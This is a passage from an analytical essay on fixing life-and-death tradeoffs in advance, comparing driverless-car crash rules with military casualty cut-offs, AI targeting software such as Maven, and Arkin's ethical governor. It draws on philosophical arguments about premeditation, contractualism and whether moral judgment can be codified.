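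People used discretion here, since they chose when to fire and could have waited. But their procedure had already narrowed what they looked for, and the White House had loosened the rules for their strikes. A casualty estimate based on who the team thought was in the truck would have included no civilians.

### Checklists and delegated authority

Other people have already shaped much of what an officer appears to decide in the moment. The five questions, the casualty tables and any cut-off value give a hurried officer reminders that a driver never has, but they also determine which facts reach the officer.

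The strike on the school in Minab followed the most deliberate kind of procedure. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the compound would have been on a target list that American staff compiled over decades and military lawyers checked. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had done so.

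By the time an officer gives the order in such a system, other people have chosen the target, the weapon and often the hour, so the officer is mostly left with a veto. The veto protects people only if the officer has a reason to use it. Deliberation with advice failed here because all the advice depended on the same outdated record, which gave reviewers little reason to doubt that the school was a military building.

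Those in authority also shape decisions by changing which ones people have to justify. Before 2017, American strikes in Somalia generally required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. President Donald Trump lifted that requirement in 2017 by designating parts of the country an area of active hostilities. The Intercept (2019) quotes Donald Bolduc, the retired brigadier general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, as saying that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that the military then carried out strikes it would previously have refused.

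### Software that proposes targets

Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for using AI in targeting, influences decisions at an even earlier stage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, describes two parts of the programme. The first is computer vision software, trained on large amounts of drone footage, that marks vehicles, people and other objects in video. The second is Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that Central Command used to prepare target lists in the Iran war. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, cautions that such software is only part of a broader change in how armed forces reason about targets.

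During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the Syrian village of Barisha. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

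The commander made the decision at Barisha, but without the software's detection, nobody would have had to judge whether the vehicle was a threat during a raid 300 metres away. If the vehicle was hostile, the detection may have protected American soldiers. But it only alerted the commander to the vehicle and gave little information about who was inside.

Software can also reduce the time each person has for judgment, even if it never gives an order. Suppose 20 officers each work 12 hours a day and check 80 proposed targets, so they have three hours per target. If software raises the number of proposals to 480 and no staff are added, they have 30 minutes. Time saved on assembling information could make up for some of the loss, but only if commanders let reviewers use it. Reviews can be far shorter than 30 minutes. An Israeli intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target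 marked by Lavender.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in the magazine Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the Iran war. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed a target or only that it displayed a map, so the figure shows how widely the military used Maven, not how often the software changed a decision. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that forces attacked more than 3,000 targets using intelligence gathered by Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model. It also quotes a warning from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, that officers may become too willing to defer to software. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has published data on how often American officers reject Maven's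 proposals.

Albergotti's sources think software was not to blame for the strike on the school. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while people had put this fixed site on the list years before. Albergotti argues AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because even an internet search would have found the school. The software might have found it if someone had connected it to the right sources. But some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, so relying on it may have contributed to the mistake even though people built the list.

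### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars' records from Somalia allow a rare comparison of strikes before and after the Maven software arrived. The military introduced it at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project Shabibi draws on. The table uses the figures that Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) took from the investigation, and the last row is calculated from them.

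| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The greater number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

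The timing also counts against treating Maven as the main cause. The administration loosened its rules in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. The largest jump came in 2017, when Maven was available for only a few weeks. Amnesty's totals differ from those of Airwars, but the rise had clearly begun before Maven arrived.

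Maven may still have contributed. Its designers wanted the military to find more targets and strike them faster, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. According to Manson, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 percent. She does not give a figure for Somalia, where the developers had gathered much of their early training footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. That attitude could have harmed civilians with or without the software.

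The headline of The Intercept's investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but could lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise. The article does not claim this. It says that other factors contributed and that Pentagon secrecy about which strikes used AI makes it almost impossible to establish the software's role. It also says there is no evidence for supporters' claim that Maven reduced harm, but the same figures could not reveal such a reduction. If Maven had cut deaths per strike by 10 percent while looser rules raised them by almost half, the totals would look just as they do. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not.

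Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the article contains no reply from the Pentagon. When Amnesty investigated strikes from the same period, United States Africa Command said Amnesty's findings did not appear likely because they contradicted the military's own intelligence. That intelligence led the task force to record a mother and her daughter as one man.

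## Whether choosing in advance changes blame and fairness

Drivers with one second to react make more mistakes than software would, but people may still forgive a bad decision made in a panic more readily than a better one made calmly. Some philosophers argue that choosing a tradeoff in advance makes a death more blameworthy, while others argue that it can make a rule fair even to the people who die because of it.

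### The premeditation argument

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit the car from behind, which would damage the car and might give its passenger whiplash. The programmers have set the car to escape a rear-end collision whenever it can do so safely, so it turns right. The truck carries on through the junction and kills two of the children.

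Lin, who invented this case, conceded that a human driver might have made the same move. He thought it easier to forgive someone who acts in the panic of the moment than a programmer who wrote the cost function a year or more earlier, far from the scene. If the programmer foresaw the deaths, he wrote, one could construe them as premeditated homicide, and if she did not, as gross negligence. In a passage that Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?* quotes, Lin described a driver's swerve as an instinctive move without forethought or malice. The argument has four steps:

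1. A driver who has a second to react cannot deliberate, so people excuse the outcome.
2. A programmer has months to deliberate.
3. Someone who causes a death after deliberating is more to blame than someone who causes it by reflex.
4. The programmer is therefore more to blame than the driver, even if both cars move in the same way and the same person dies.

The first step is true of the last second before a crash, but drivers also make calm choices earlier. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a child runs out from behind parked cars and a driver cannot stop in time. If he was driving carefully, he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he could not stop only because he was driving ten miles an hour too fast, people blame him, and his panic at the end does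 not excuse him. A programmer who decides how fast a car should pass parked vans is in much the same position as a driver choosing his speed, so the contrast between driver and programmer is smaller than Lin's example implies.

### Excuses and justifications

The third step depends on the distinction lawyers and philosophers draw between excuses and justifications. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies deserving full blame for it, while someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. A driver who panics and swerves into a cyclist has an excuse. A programmer cannot claim panic, but she doesn't need an excuse if her rule was justified.

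Hospitals face a similar situation when they write rules for treating patients after a disaster. The doctors decide calmly, perhaps years ahead, that some patients will wait while others go into surgery, and some of those who wait may die. If the rules are good, nobody accuses the doctors of premeditated homicide, although they had plenty of time to think. Deliberation makes a wrongful killing worse because the killer had the chance to reconsider, but it does not make a justified decision wrongful.

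The third step is therefore true only of wrongful choices. The argument shows that programmers have to justify outcomes for which drivers need only an excuse, which is a weaker conclusion than Lin's phrase "premeditated homicide" suggests. Lin came close to this conclusion when he wrote that carmakers can't appeal to reasonable instincts and so are responsible for deciding better than a surprised driver would.

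Premeditation also normally describes people who plan to kill. Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill someone, but they don't intend anyone's death. Highway engineers likewise know that people will die on some of the roads they approve.

In the junction case, the programmer's rule has no good justification, because it spares one person whiplash and leaves the children exposed to the truck. If she foresaw this and left the rule unchanged, she deserves severe blame. If she didn't foresee it, Lin's charge of gross negligence may or may not be fair. A stationary car often shields people crossing in front of it, so a careful team would probably have tested that situation. But a careful team could miss a rarer combination of circumstances without being negligent.

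Lin also asked whether a random choice might be better than a predetermined one. Randomising would not remove the premeditation, because a programmer would have calmly decided to choose the victim at random.

### Who answers for the death?

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but emergency braking had been switched off to make erratic behaviour less likely. The system was not designed to alert the safety driver behind the wheel. Police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a streamed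 television show, and she braked only after the impact.

Switching off the emergency brake was a tradeoff fixed in advance between smoother driving and the risk that the car would not stop when someone needed it to. The people who made this choice relied on the safety driver to compensate. Chesterman lists Uber, the driver, the maker of the AI system, the car itself and nobody as possible answers to who was responsible, and observes that most people find "nobody" wrong.

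The user is a poor candidate for blame once cars no longer need supervision. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German statistics for 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. They suppose a safer automated car might have one about every two million kilometres. Someone who travels 50 kilometres a day would take about 110 years to cover that distance, and few people could stay alert for that long with nothing to do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a form of defamation for the state to blame such a person for a death he had no real chance of preventing. A paid safety driver in a test vehicle has accepted a duty to watch the road, but has the same limits on attention.

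They would still hold a manufacturer liable if it knowingly sold a car with a major defect because the repair was too expensive, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto. But if automated cars save lives, they argue, the state has a strong moral reason to limit liability enough for companies to keep developing them. Users would then share much of the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend on the distance they travel. Every user imposes a similar risk on other people, and the one whose car kills somebody has merely been unlucky.

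The same reasoning can apply to the people who write rules. Suppose two manufacturers install identical weights in equally large fleets, and only one of the fleets kills a pedestrian that year. The companies made the same choice, so if the weights were indefensible, both did wrong, and if the weights were sound, the death does not make one of them guilty. Inspectors can therefore judge the people who wrote a rule before anybody dies, which they cannot do with a driver's reflex.

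Liability can also distort the rule itself. Lin describes a driver who is about to run over five pedestrians when the car takes control and swerves, killing one pedestrian. The manufacturer might not have been responsible for the five deaths if the car had left the driver in control, but it is responsible for the one. A company that thought only about lawsuits might therefore prefer a car that does not intervene.

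### Accepting a rule before anyone knows the victims

Lin raised a related worry about automated cars in general. If they halved the 32,000 yearly deaths on American roads, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and causing the deaths of 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Lin found this trading of lives troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin took the worry seriously because they hold that a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others, however many, but they denied that automated cars do this.

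In their view, whether a measure is in someone's interest depends on what people could reasonably expect when they adopted it. They imagine a man who has to travel from Egypt to South Africa and is advised to fly because flying is safer than going by boat. Even if his plane crashes, the advice was good. Glued-in windscreens improve safety, but occasionally one delays a rescue and the person inside bleeds to death. The windscreen was still in that person's interest, because nobody could have known beforehand who would need a quick rescue.

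The German ethics commission reasoned about crash software in much the same way. To illustrate the argument, suppose a country has ten million road users, each with a 10 in a million chance of dying on the road in a given year. A new rule lowers that chance to 6 in a million for everyone.

| | Deaths without the rule | Deaths with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who would die either way | 45 | 45 |
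| People whom the rule saves | 55 | 0 |
| People who die because of the rule | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Nobody knows beforehand which row they will be in. The rule gives each person a 5.5 in a million chance of being saved and a 1.5 in a million chance of dying because of it. Everyone therefore has reason to accept it, including the 15 people it will kill. If this is right, choosing before anyone knew the victims gives the people who wrote the rule the justification that the premeditation argument requires.

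The argument shows that people would have reason to agree, but not that anybody has agreed. Lin described a car that drives over a cliff to avoid a school bus, killing its only passenger. He thought the sacrifice might be noble if the passenger chose it, but criminal if nobody had told the passenger it was possible. He advised carmakers to explain such rules publicly beforehand. A passenger who hears the explanation can refuse to get in, but a pedestrian cannot avoid the cars so easily.

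### The complaint of the person who dies

A relative of one of the 15 could reply that the victim would be alive without the rule, and that a lower risk is no use to her now. Philosophers call this an ex post objection because it depends on knowing who the victims are. An ex ante judgment is based only on what people could expect beforehand.

The disagreement matters most to contractualists, who agree with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that an act is right only if it can be justified to everyone it affects. They do not let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an ex ante version of this theory. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains it with one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

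- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.
- The third cures 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already identify.

Judged ex post, the first vaccine is the best, because about 1,000 children will die with the second and each of them loses far more than the use of a leg. Frick considered what a doctor would choose for one child, Ann, if nobody else existed. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine then gives Ann 8 and the second an average of 9.99, so the doctor should give her the second. The same is true of every other child, so the doctor can afterwards tell each family that the choice was in their own child's best interest. Frick would reject the third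 vaccine because the doctor could not truthfully say this to the families of the 1,000 identified children.

Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must choose where the villain shoots. One box is made of ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill Zeta, the woman inside. The other 25 are made of extra-heavy glass. Shots at them will only crack the glass, but the debris will disfigure all 25 people for life and reduce the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander refuses to choose, the villain will kill everyone. A contractualist would save Zeta, because none of the others stands to lose nearly as much.

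If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Each hostage's average outcome is about 9.62 with the single fatal shot and about 9.52 with the 25 other shots. Under Frick's theory, one should therefore kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why the opaque glass should matter, and his objection applies equally to programmers who defend a rule by saying they did not know whom it would kill.

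The objection is much weaker against the rule in the table. Sparing the hostages a lesser injury means that someone dies, whereas the choice about the rule is between 15 deaths and 55. Without the rule, 55 people would die who could have lived, and each would have as serious a complaint as any of the 15. When the individual losses are equal, it seems reasonable to save the greater number, though not all contractualists agree about why.

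Rüger's objection has more force against the weights a planner gives to speed and comfort. Suppose cars drove a little faster, so that everyone's yearly risk rose from 6 to 7 in a million and everyone saved ten hours. Many people would accept this, since they take larger risks for smaller gains. But ten more people would die each year, and no one else would lose anything comparable by arriving later. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that if contractualists count actual outcomes, they have difficulty justifying the risks that most public policies create, and if they count only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their theory differs from adding up costs and benefits. This dilemma seems to be a problem for any rule about speed, and I see no way for an engineer to escape it by calculating more carefully.

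A fair gamble also leaves open what the survivors owe the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why people harmed by useful but risky practices should receive compensation. Road users might well vote for compensation, because paying a million euros to each of 60 bereaved families would cost each road user 6 euros a year. But compensation would then be a popular policy rather than something the families were owed.

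### When a rule raises somebody's risk

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin qualify their argument by noting that it could be a major ethical problem if the cars increased the risk to an identifiable group. Such an increase can be missed if we look only at the average. Suppose 500,000 of the ten million road users cycle regularly, and the rule raises their risk from 10 to 12 in a million while lowering everyone else's to 5.7. The total is still about 60 deaths, but the cyclists would have good reason to refuse. Lin's helmeted motorcyclists could object in the same way.

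Rüger reports that Frick would allow a vaccine with unidentified victims if identifying them in advance were too expensive. Carmakers can hardly use this defence for not knowing which groups their rules endanger, because they could run their planner through simulated traffic and count who gets hurt. But the condition becomes difficult to apply if the groups are very small, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not specify how large a group has to be. With enough data, an analyst could probably find someone whose risk rises under any rule, such as a man who crosses the same awkward junction every evening.

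A rule that lowers everyone's risk may still be unfair if another rule would share the benefit more evenly. Suppose passengers and pedestrians each face a yearly risk of 10 in a million. One rule lowers it to 4 for passengers and 9 for pedestrians, and another lowers it to 6 and 7. Both groups gain from either rule, but the pedestrians can reasonably object to the first.

### Civilians who gain nothing from the rule

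The case for prior acceptance is much weaker in war. If an army plans 50 strikes on a city of 100,000 people and expects eight civilian casualties from each, every resident faces about a 4 in 1,000 risk of becoming a casualty. If the strikes protect soldiers or towns on the attacker's side, the residents bear that risk for other people's benefit. The residents are also an identifiable group, since the superiors who set the cut-off value know which side's civilians live near the targets.

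Some strikes benefit the people nearby. If the enemy were shelling the residents' district and would injure 600 of them, strikes that prevented this and injured 400 would lower their risk from 6 to 4 in 1,000. The argument could then justify the strikes, provided the army was honest about the figures. If it isn't, residents cannot vote its leaders out, whereas pedestrians can at least vote for the legislators who regulate cars.

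Most residents are worse off under cut-off values than they would be with no strike at all. A defender of cut-off values might instead compare them with unlimited bombing, which would be worse for the residents. But that comparison is less fair, because the army has no right to bomb without limit and so cannot count its restraint as a benefit to them.

The rule of proportionality has a better claim to general acceptance than a particular number chosen by one army. Someone who did not know which country she would live in might well prefer a world in which every army must avoid excessive harm to civilians. She would have much less reason to accept the number, because that army's commanders already know which side they are on.

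### Being able to hold back

The car in the opening case will endanger someone whatever it does, whereas the officer can call off the strike and leave the residents no worse off. The car resembles Foot's tram driver, and the officer resembles her judge. If Foot was right to treat the driver's and the judge's choices differently, the officer needs a stronger justification for eight deaths than the programmers need for one.

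Holding back also lets the officer learn more. An hour later, the families may have gone out or the commander may have driven away alone. A car that is about to hit someone gains nothing by waiting. The chance to learn more is therefore a reason against letting a number fixed in advance settle a strike, but not against fixing a car's weights in advance.

The contrast is not absolute, since waiting can lead to deaths elsewhere, and carmakers can also hold back by making cars slower or not selling them. The law of war permits some attacks that will kill civilians, so it does not treat the duty not to injure as decisive. Anyone who accepts that law must therefore accept that an officer may sometimes proceed when he could have stopped. But because he could have stopped, he still needs a reason for the particular strike, and a number set months earlier is not such a reason.

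### Would announcing the limits help?

Armies usually keep cut-off values secret. Publishing them would let outsiders compare the limits with what the strikes did, and might let civilians protect themselves. Announcing a limit can also create an obligation, as the mayor's promise does in Thomson's example.

A number would be little practical help to a family, however. Parents who read that an officer may approve strikes expected to cause up to ten casualties would still not know who lives upstairs or what analysts have estimated for their building. Even if they knew, they might have nowhere else to go. A prohibition would help them more. If an army promised not to attack a listed school or hospital, or never to strike homes at night, families would know where and when they were safer, as long as the army kept its word.

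Publishing the rules can also help people exploit them. Lin expected that drivers would cut in front of automated cars once they knew the cars would give way. An enemy commander who knew that strikes above ten expected civilian casualties needed higher approval could move in above a crowded shop. Fighters can already exploit the law's protection of civilians, but if the number were published they would know how many civilians they needed nearby. This may be a good reason to keep the number secret, but then the military cannot claim that residents accepted the limit, and residents cannot use it to plan.

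### Commanders already decide calmly

Someone might object that the premeditation argument does not apply to cut-off values, because commanders rarely act by reflex. Staff may study a building for weeks before an officer orders a strike. That officer could not claim panic as an excuse even without a cut-off value, and a strike ordered after a month's planning is as premeditated as the cut-off that governed it.

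This is largely right, except for hurried decisions, such as when troops under fire call for help. An officer who misjudges the danger then may deserve some of the leniency that people show a startled driver. For planned strikes, the more serious question is how blame is divided among the people who decided. The officer can say the estimate was within the limit, while the superiors who set the limit can say they expected officers to judge each case. If both defences succeed, nobody is held responsible for the residents' deaths.

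The officer and his superiors should not both be excused for a strike that falls within a preset limit on expected civilian deaths. The superiors are responsible for setting the limit, even if they never heard of this building, because they knew roughly how many strikes to expect and could foresee the total harm the limit would allow. The officer is responsible for the strike itself. Chesterman separates the problem of managing risk, which he associates with driverless cars, from the moral question of delegating intentional life-and-death decisions to machines. A cut-off value does not delegate the decision to a machine, and the officer can still refuse a strike whose estimate is within the limit, a power that a driverless car's passenger has given up.

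## Whether such a tradeoff can be written as a rule

An officer who refuses a strike that falls within the limit is using judgment that the limit does not contain. Some philosophers think no rule could contain it, so a tradeoff fixed in advance will always leave something out, however careful people are. Engineers and lawyers who want to build the rule of proportionality into weapons think they can write down enough of it to be useful.

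### The argument that nobody can codify moral judgment

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised two objections to autonomous weapons that they wanted to hold however good the technology became. The first is about codifying moral judgment, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles that a programmer could turn into instructions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets the argument out in three steps:

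1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgment.

The conclusion that armies should not use these weapons also depends on the assumption that whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war must exercise moral judgment.

The second step draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Suppose an army forbids any strike expected to cause more than ten civilian casualties. A rocket crew may be about to fire on a crowded town, so the army adds an exception for imminent attacks. But another crew's rockets will probably land in an empty field, so the exception needs an exception. On McDowell's view, nobody could ever finish the list of exceptions.

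The first step is less secure. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that engineers need not write out principles if a machine can infer its own from many sample cases. Learned driving policies already respond to situations that nobody described in a rule. But a network trained on examples may fail in the unusual cases that worried McDowell, because it has seen few of them.

Even if both steps are true, they do not show that pre-set tradeoffs are wrong in general. A cut-off value of ten is not meant to codify morality, just as a speed limit is not meant to codify good driving. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is too high in fog and too low for an ambulance, but it is still worth having because careful drivers slow down in fog and the law makes exceptions for ambulances. McDowell's argument implies that a rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. How much this matters depends on how often the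 rule is wrong and whether anyone can intervene when it is.

Purves and colleagues distinguished three kinds of mistake. A machine can get the facts wrong, apply the wrong moral judgment, or carry out a sound decision badly, for example by firing too late. They conceded that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the problem this creates for them with two invented error rates. A soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, while a machine without moral judgment does so 5 percent of the time. Over 200 attacks, the soldier would pick 40 wrong targets and the machine 10. If real error rates were similar, it would be hard to explain to the 30 additional victims why the army had preferred the soldier.

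### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection would apply even to a machine that did everything a good soldier would do. Purves and colleagues held that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, as when a soldier spares a family because killing them would be terrible, and that a machine cannot do this. They compared such a machine to a sociopath who joins an army defending his country. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and obeys the rules on sparing civilians and on proportionality, but only because he likes following orders. They argued that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

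A driverless car has no moral reasons either when its software chooses between a pedestrian and a cyclist. Purves and colleagues saw this difficulty, and they had hoped to find an objection to autonomous weapons that would not apply to cars. They answered first that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that lethal choices are not part of a car's everyday operation. Their second answer was that cars would make such choices rarely, whereas weapons would make them continually. If these answers failed, they were prepared to accept that the objection applied to cars too, because they thought any machine should meet a high bar before it makes life-and-death decisions, and that perhaps none could.

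Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that the reasons given for treating weapons differently from cars fail and that philosophers apply a double standard. When nobody is clearly responsible for a machine's fatal mistake, they treat this as a reason to ban weapons but as a puzzle to solve for cars. Critics doubt that a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, yet they expect a car to understand a police officer's hand signals and anticipate drivers who break the rules. Dombrovszki replied that the two machines differ only slightly in how often they make lethal choices, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets and only accidental killings of civilians should count. On the question of purpose, he argued that a country may use weapons to defend itself. He added that soldiers act under orders, so it may be enough for their commanders to have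 the right intentions.

Dombrovszki's reply about frequency misses the point of the sociopath example, because Purves and colleagues find the sociopath's killings troubling even though his victims are lawful targets. The comparison of what the two machines have to recognise is fairer, although fighters often disguise themselves and road users seldom do. Dombrovszki also called judging whether an attack is proportionate a computational task, which machines do better than people. That is true of estimating casualties, but not of weighing them against military advantage.

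The reply about commanders is the most useful one for tradeoffs set in advance. The people who chose a weight in a cost function have reasons for it, even though the weight itself has none. Programmers may count a pedestrian's injury the same as a passenger's because they believe both people matter equally, and the car then carries out a decision they made for a good reason. The reply works less well for a strike, because the superiors' reason for setting a limit is not a reason for this particular attack. That objection to letting a number authorise a strike applies regardless of what goes on inside a machine.

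*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. A weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons, such as revenge, may be morally preferable to them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledged that critics had struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They proposed that soldiers give up their right not to be killed only to other human beings, because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. This would separate weapons from cars, since road users do not give up that right. But the argument protects only soldiers. The families living above the enemy commander never gave up their right to anyone, so it does not help decide how many of them a limit may put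 in danger.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin hoped that robots would treat people more humanely on the battlefield than people treat each other. As Schieman summarises the case, robots would be free of anger and fear, and engineers could program them to be more cautious about harming bystanders. Arkin admitted that this was not simple, since even people struggle to tell whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of war.

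With money from the United States Army's research office, his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a component called the ethical governor. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and blocks any attack that fails one of its tests. In outline, it works like this:

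1. The robot's sensors classify the target, for instance as a combatant, and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire.
2. The governor checks every active prohibition, such as the ban on attacking near a cultural landmark. A single violation stops the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack. If they do not, the robot carries on with its mission.
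4. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to the surroundings.
5. If that harm is too high for the military importance of the target, the governor moves on to a less effective weapon and searches again. If every weapon fails, the robot does not fire.

The designers stored the law of war separately from the orders for each mission and required two people's permission to change it. They ran the prototype in a simulator and assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets well enough. Hyman reported that Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use his design.

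Programmers can write the second and third tests fairly easily because each is a list of conditions that are either met or not. The fifth is harder to write because it depends on what counts as "too high". The governor can compare harm with importance only if somebody has already decided how much harm each degree of importance justifies. This is the coefficient that the Israeli researchers hoped to get from military and academic experts but did not find.

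The outline also contains a mistake that any reader can spot. The search ends with the first weapon that passes. Suppose the largest bomb would cause four civilian casualties, a smaller one that is nearly as likely to destroy the target would cause one, and the acceptable harm is five. The governor would choose the large bomb without testing the smaller one, in breach of the duty to take precautions. A programmer could fix this by making the governor test every weapon before choosing. An officer's habit of reaching for the largest bomb the limit allows might go unnoticed for years.

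### Limits that commanders load into the weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, defended having commanders decide before the mission how many civilian casualties would be too many. To use invented figures, commanders might accept two for a tank and ten for a rocket launcher, and the weapon would compare its own casualty estimate with the limit for the target it had found. Like the old American cut-off values, these limits vary with the target. Below the old limits, an officer decided whether to attack, but here the weapon would attack. A person still makes the moral judgment, but about tanks in general, perhaps days before the weapon finds a particular tank.

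Commanders can also choose a place and time where the number hardly matters. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, or against warships far from shipping routes. It would have to stay inside a set area and, arguably, stop after a set time, since few places are always empty of civilians. A weapon meant for cities would need to tell civilians from soldiers. In a separate reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt (2013) compared autonomous weapons with rifles, which are lawful even though someone can use one to shoot a civilian.

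Schmitt and Thurnher also warned against expecting too much of human operators. In 1988, the computers on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew close to two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher legal standard than weapons that people operate.

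MacIntosh argued that robots could become unbiased enforcers of law, which would perfect the rule of law. Consistency is an advantage when the rule is good, but an unbiased machine would apply a limit of 20 civilian deaths per junior fighter as consistently as a limit of zero.

### What the critics ask for

Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012. It doubted that they could recognise a fighter who was surrendering or wore no uniform, and thought that judging proportionality required a subjective sense of context that a machine would lack. By 2025 it was calling for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest.

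The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in 2021, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example to those where no civilians are present. It also recommended that people supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

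Schmitt and Thurnher described several of these limits. They disagree with the Red Cross less about setting limits in advance than about whether those limits can replace a person's judgment of a specific attack. The Red Cross wants narrow limits on area and time so that a person can still make that judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher think the person's judgment can be complete before the weapon is launched.

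The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, rejected this. He argued that a person must make an informed and considered decision before each use of lethal force, and that this authority cannot be delegated to an automated process. He also said this person needs training, information and enough time. Somebody who approves a list of targets on a screen without these may be no better than an automaton. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target would probably fail this test, so Asaro's principle rules out some decisions that people already make, as well as those they might hand over to machines.

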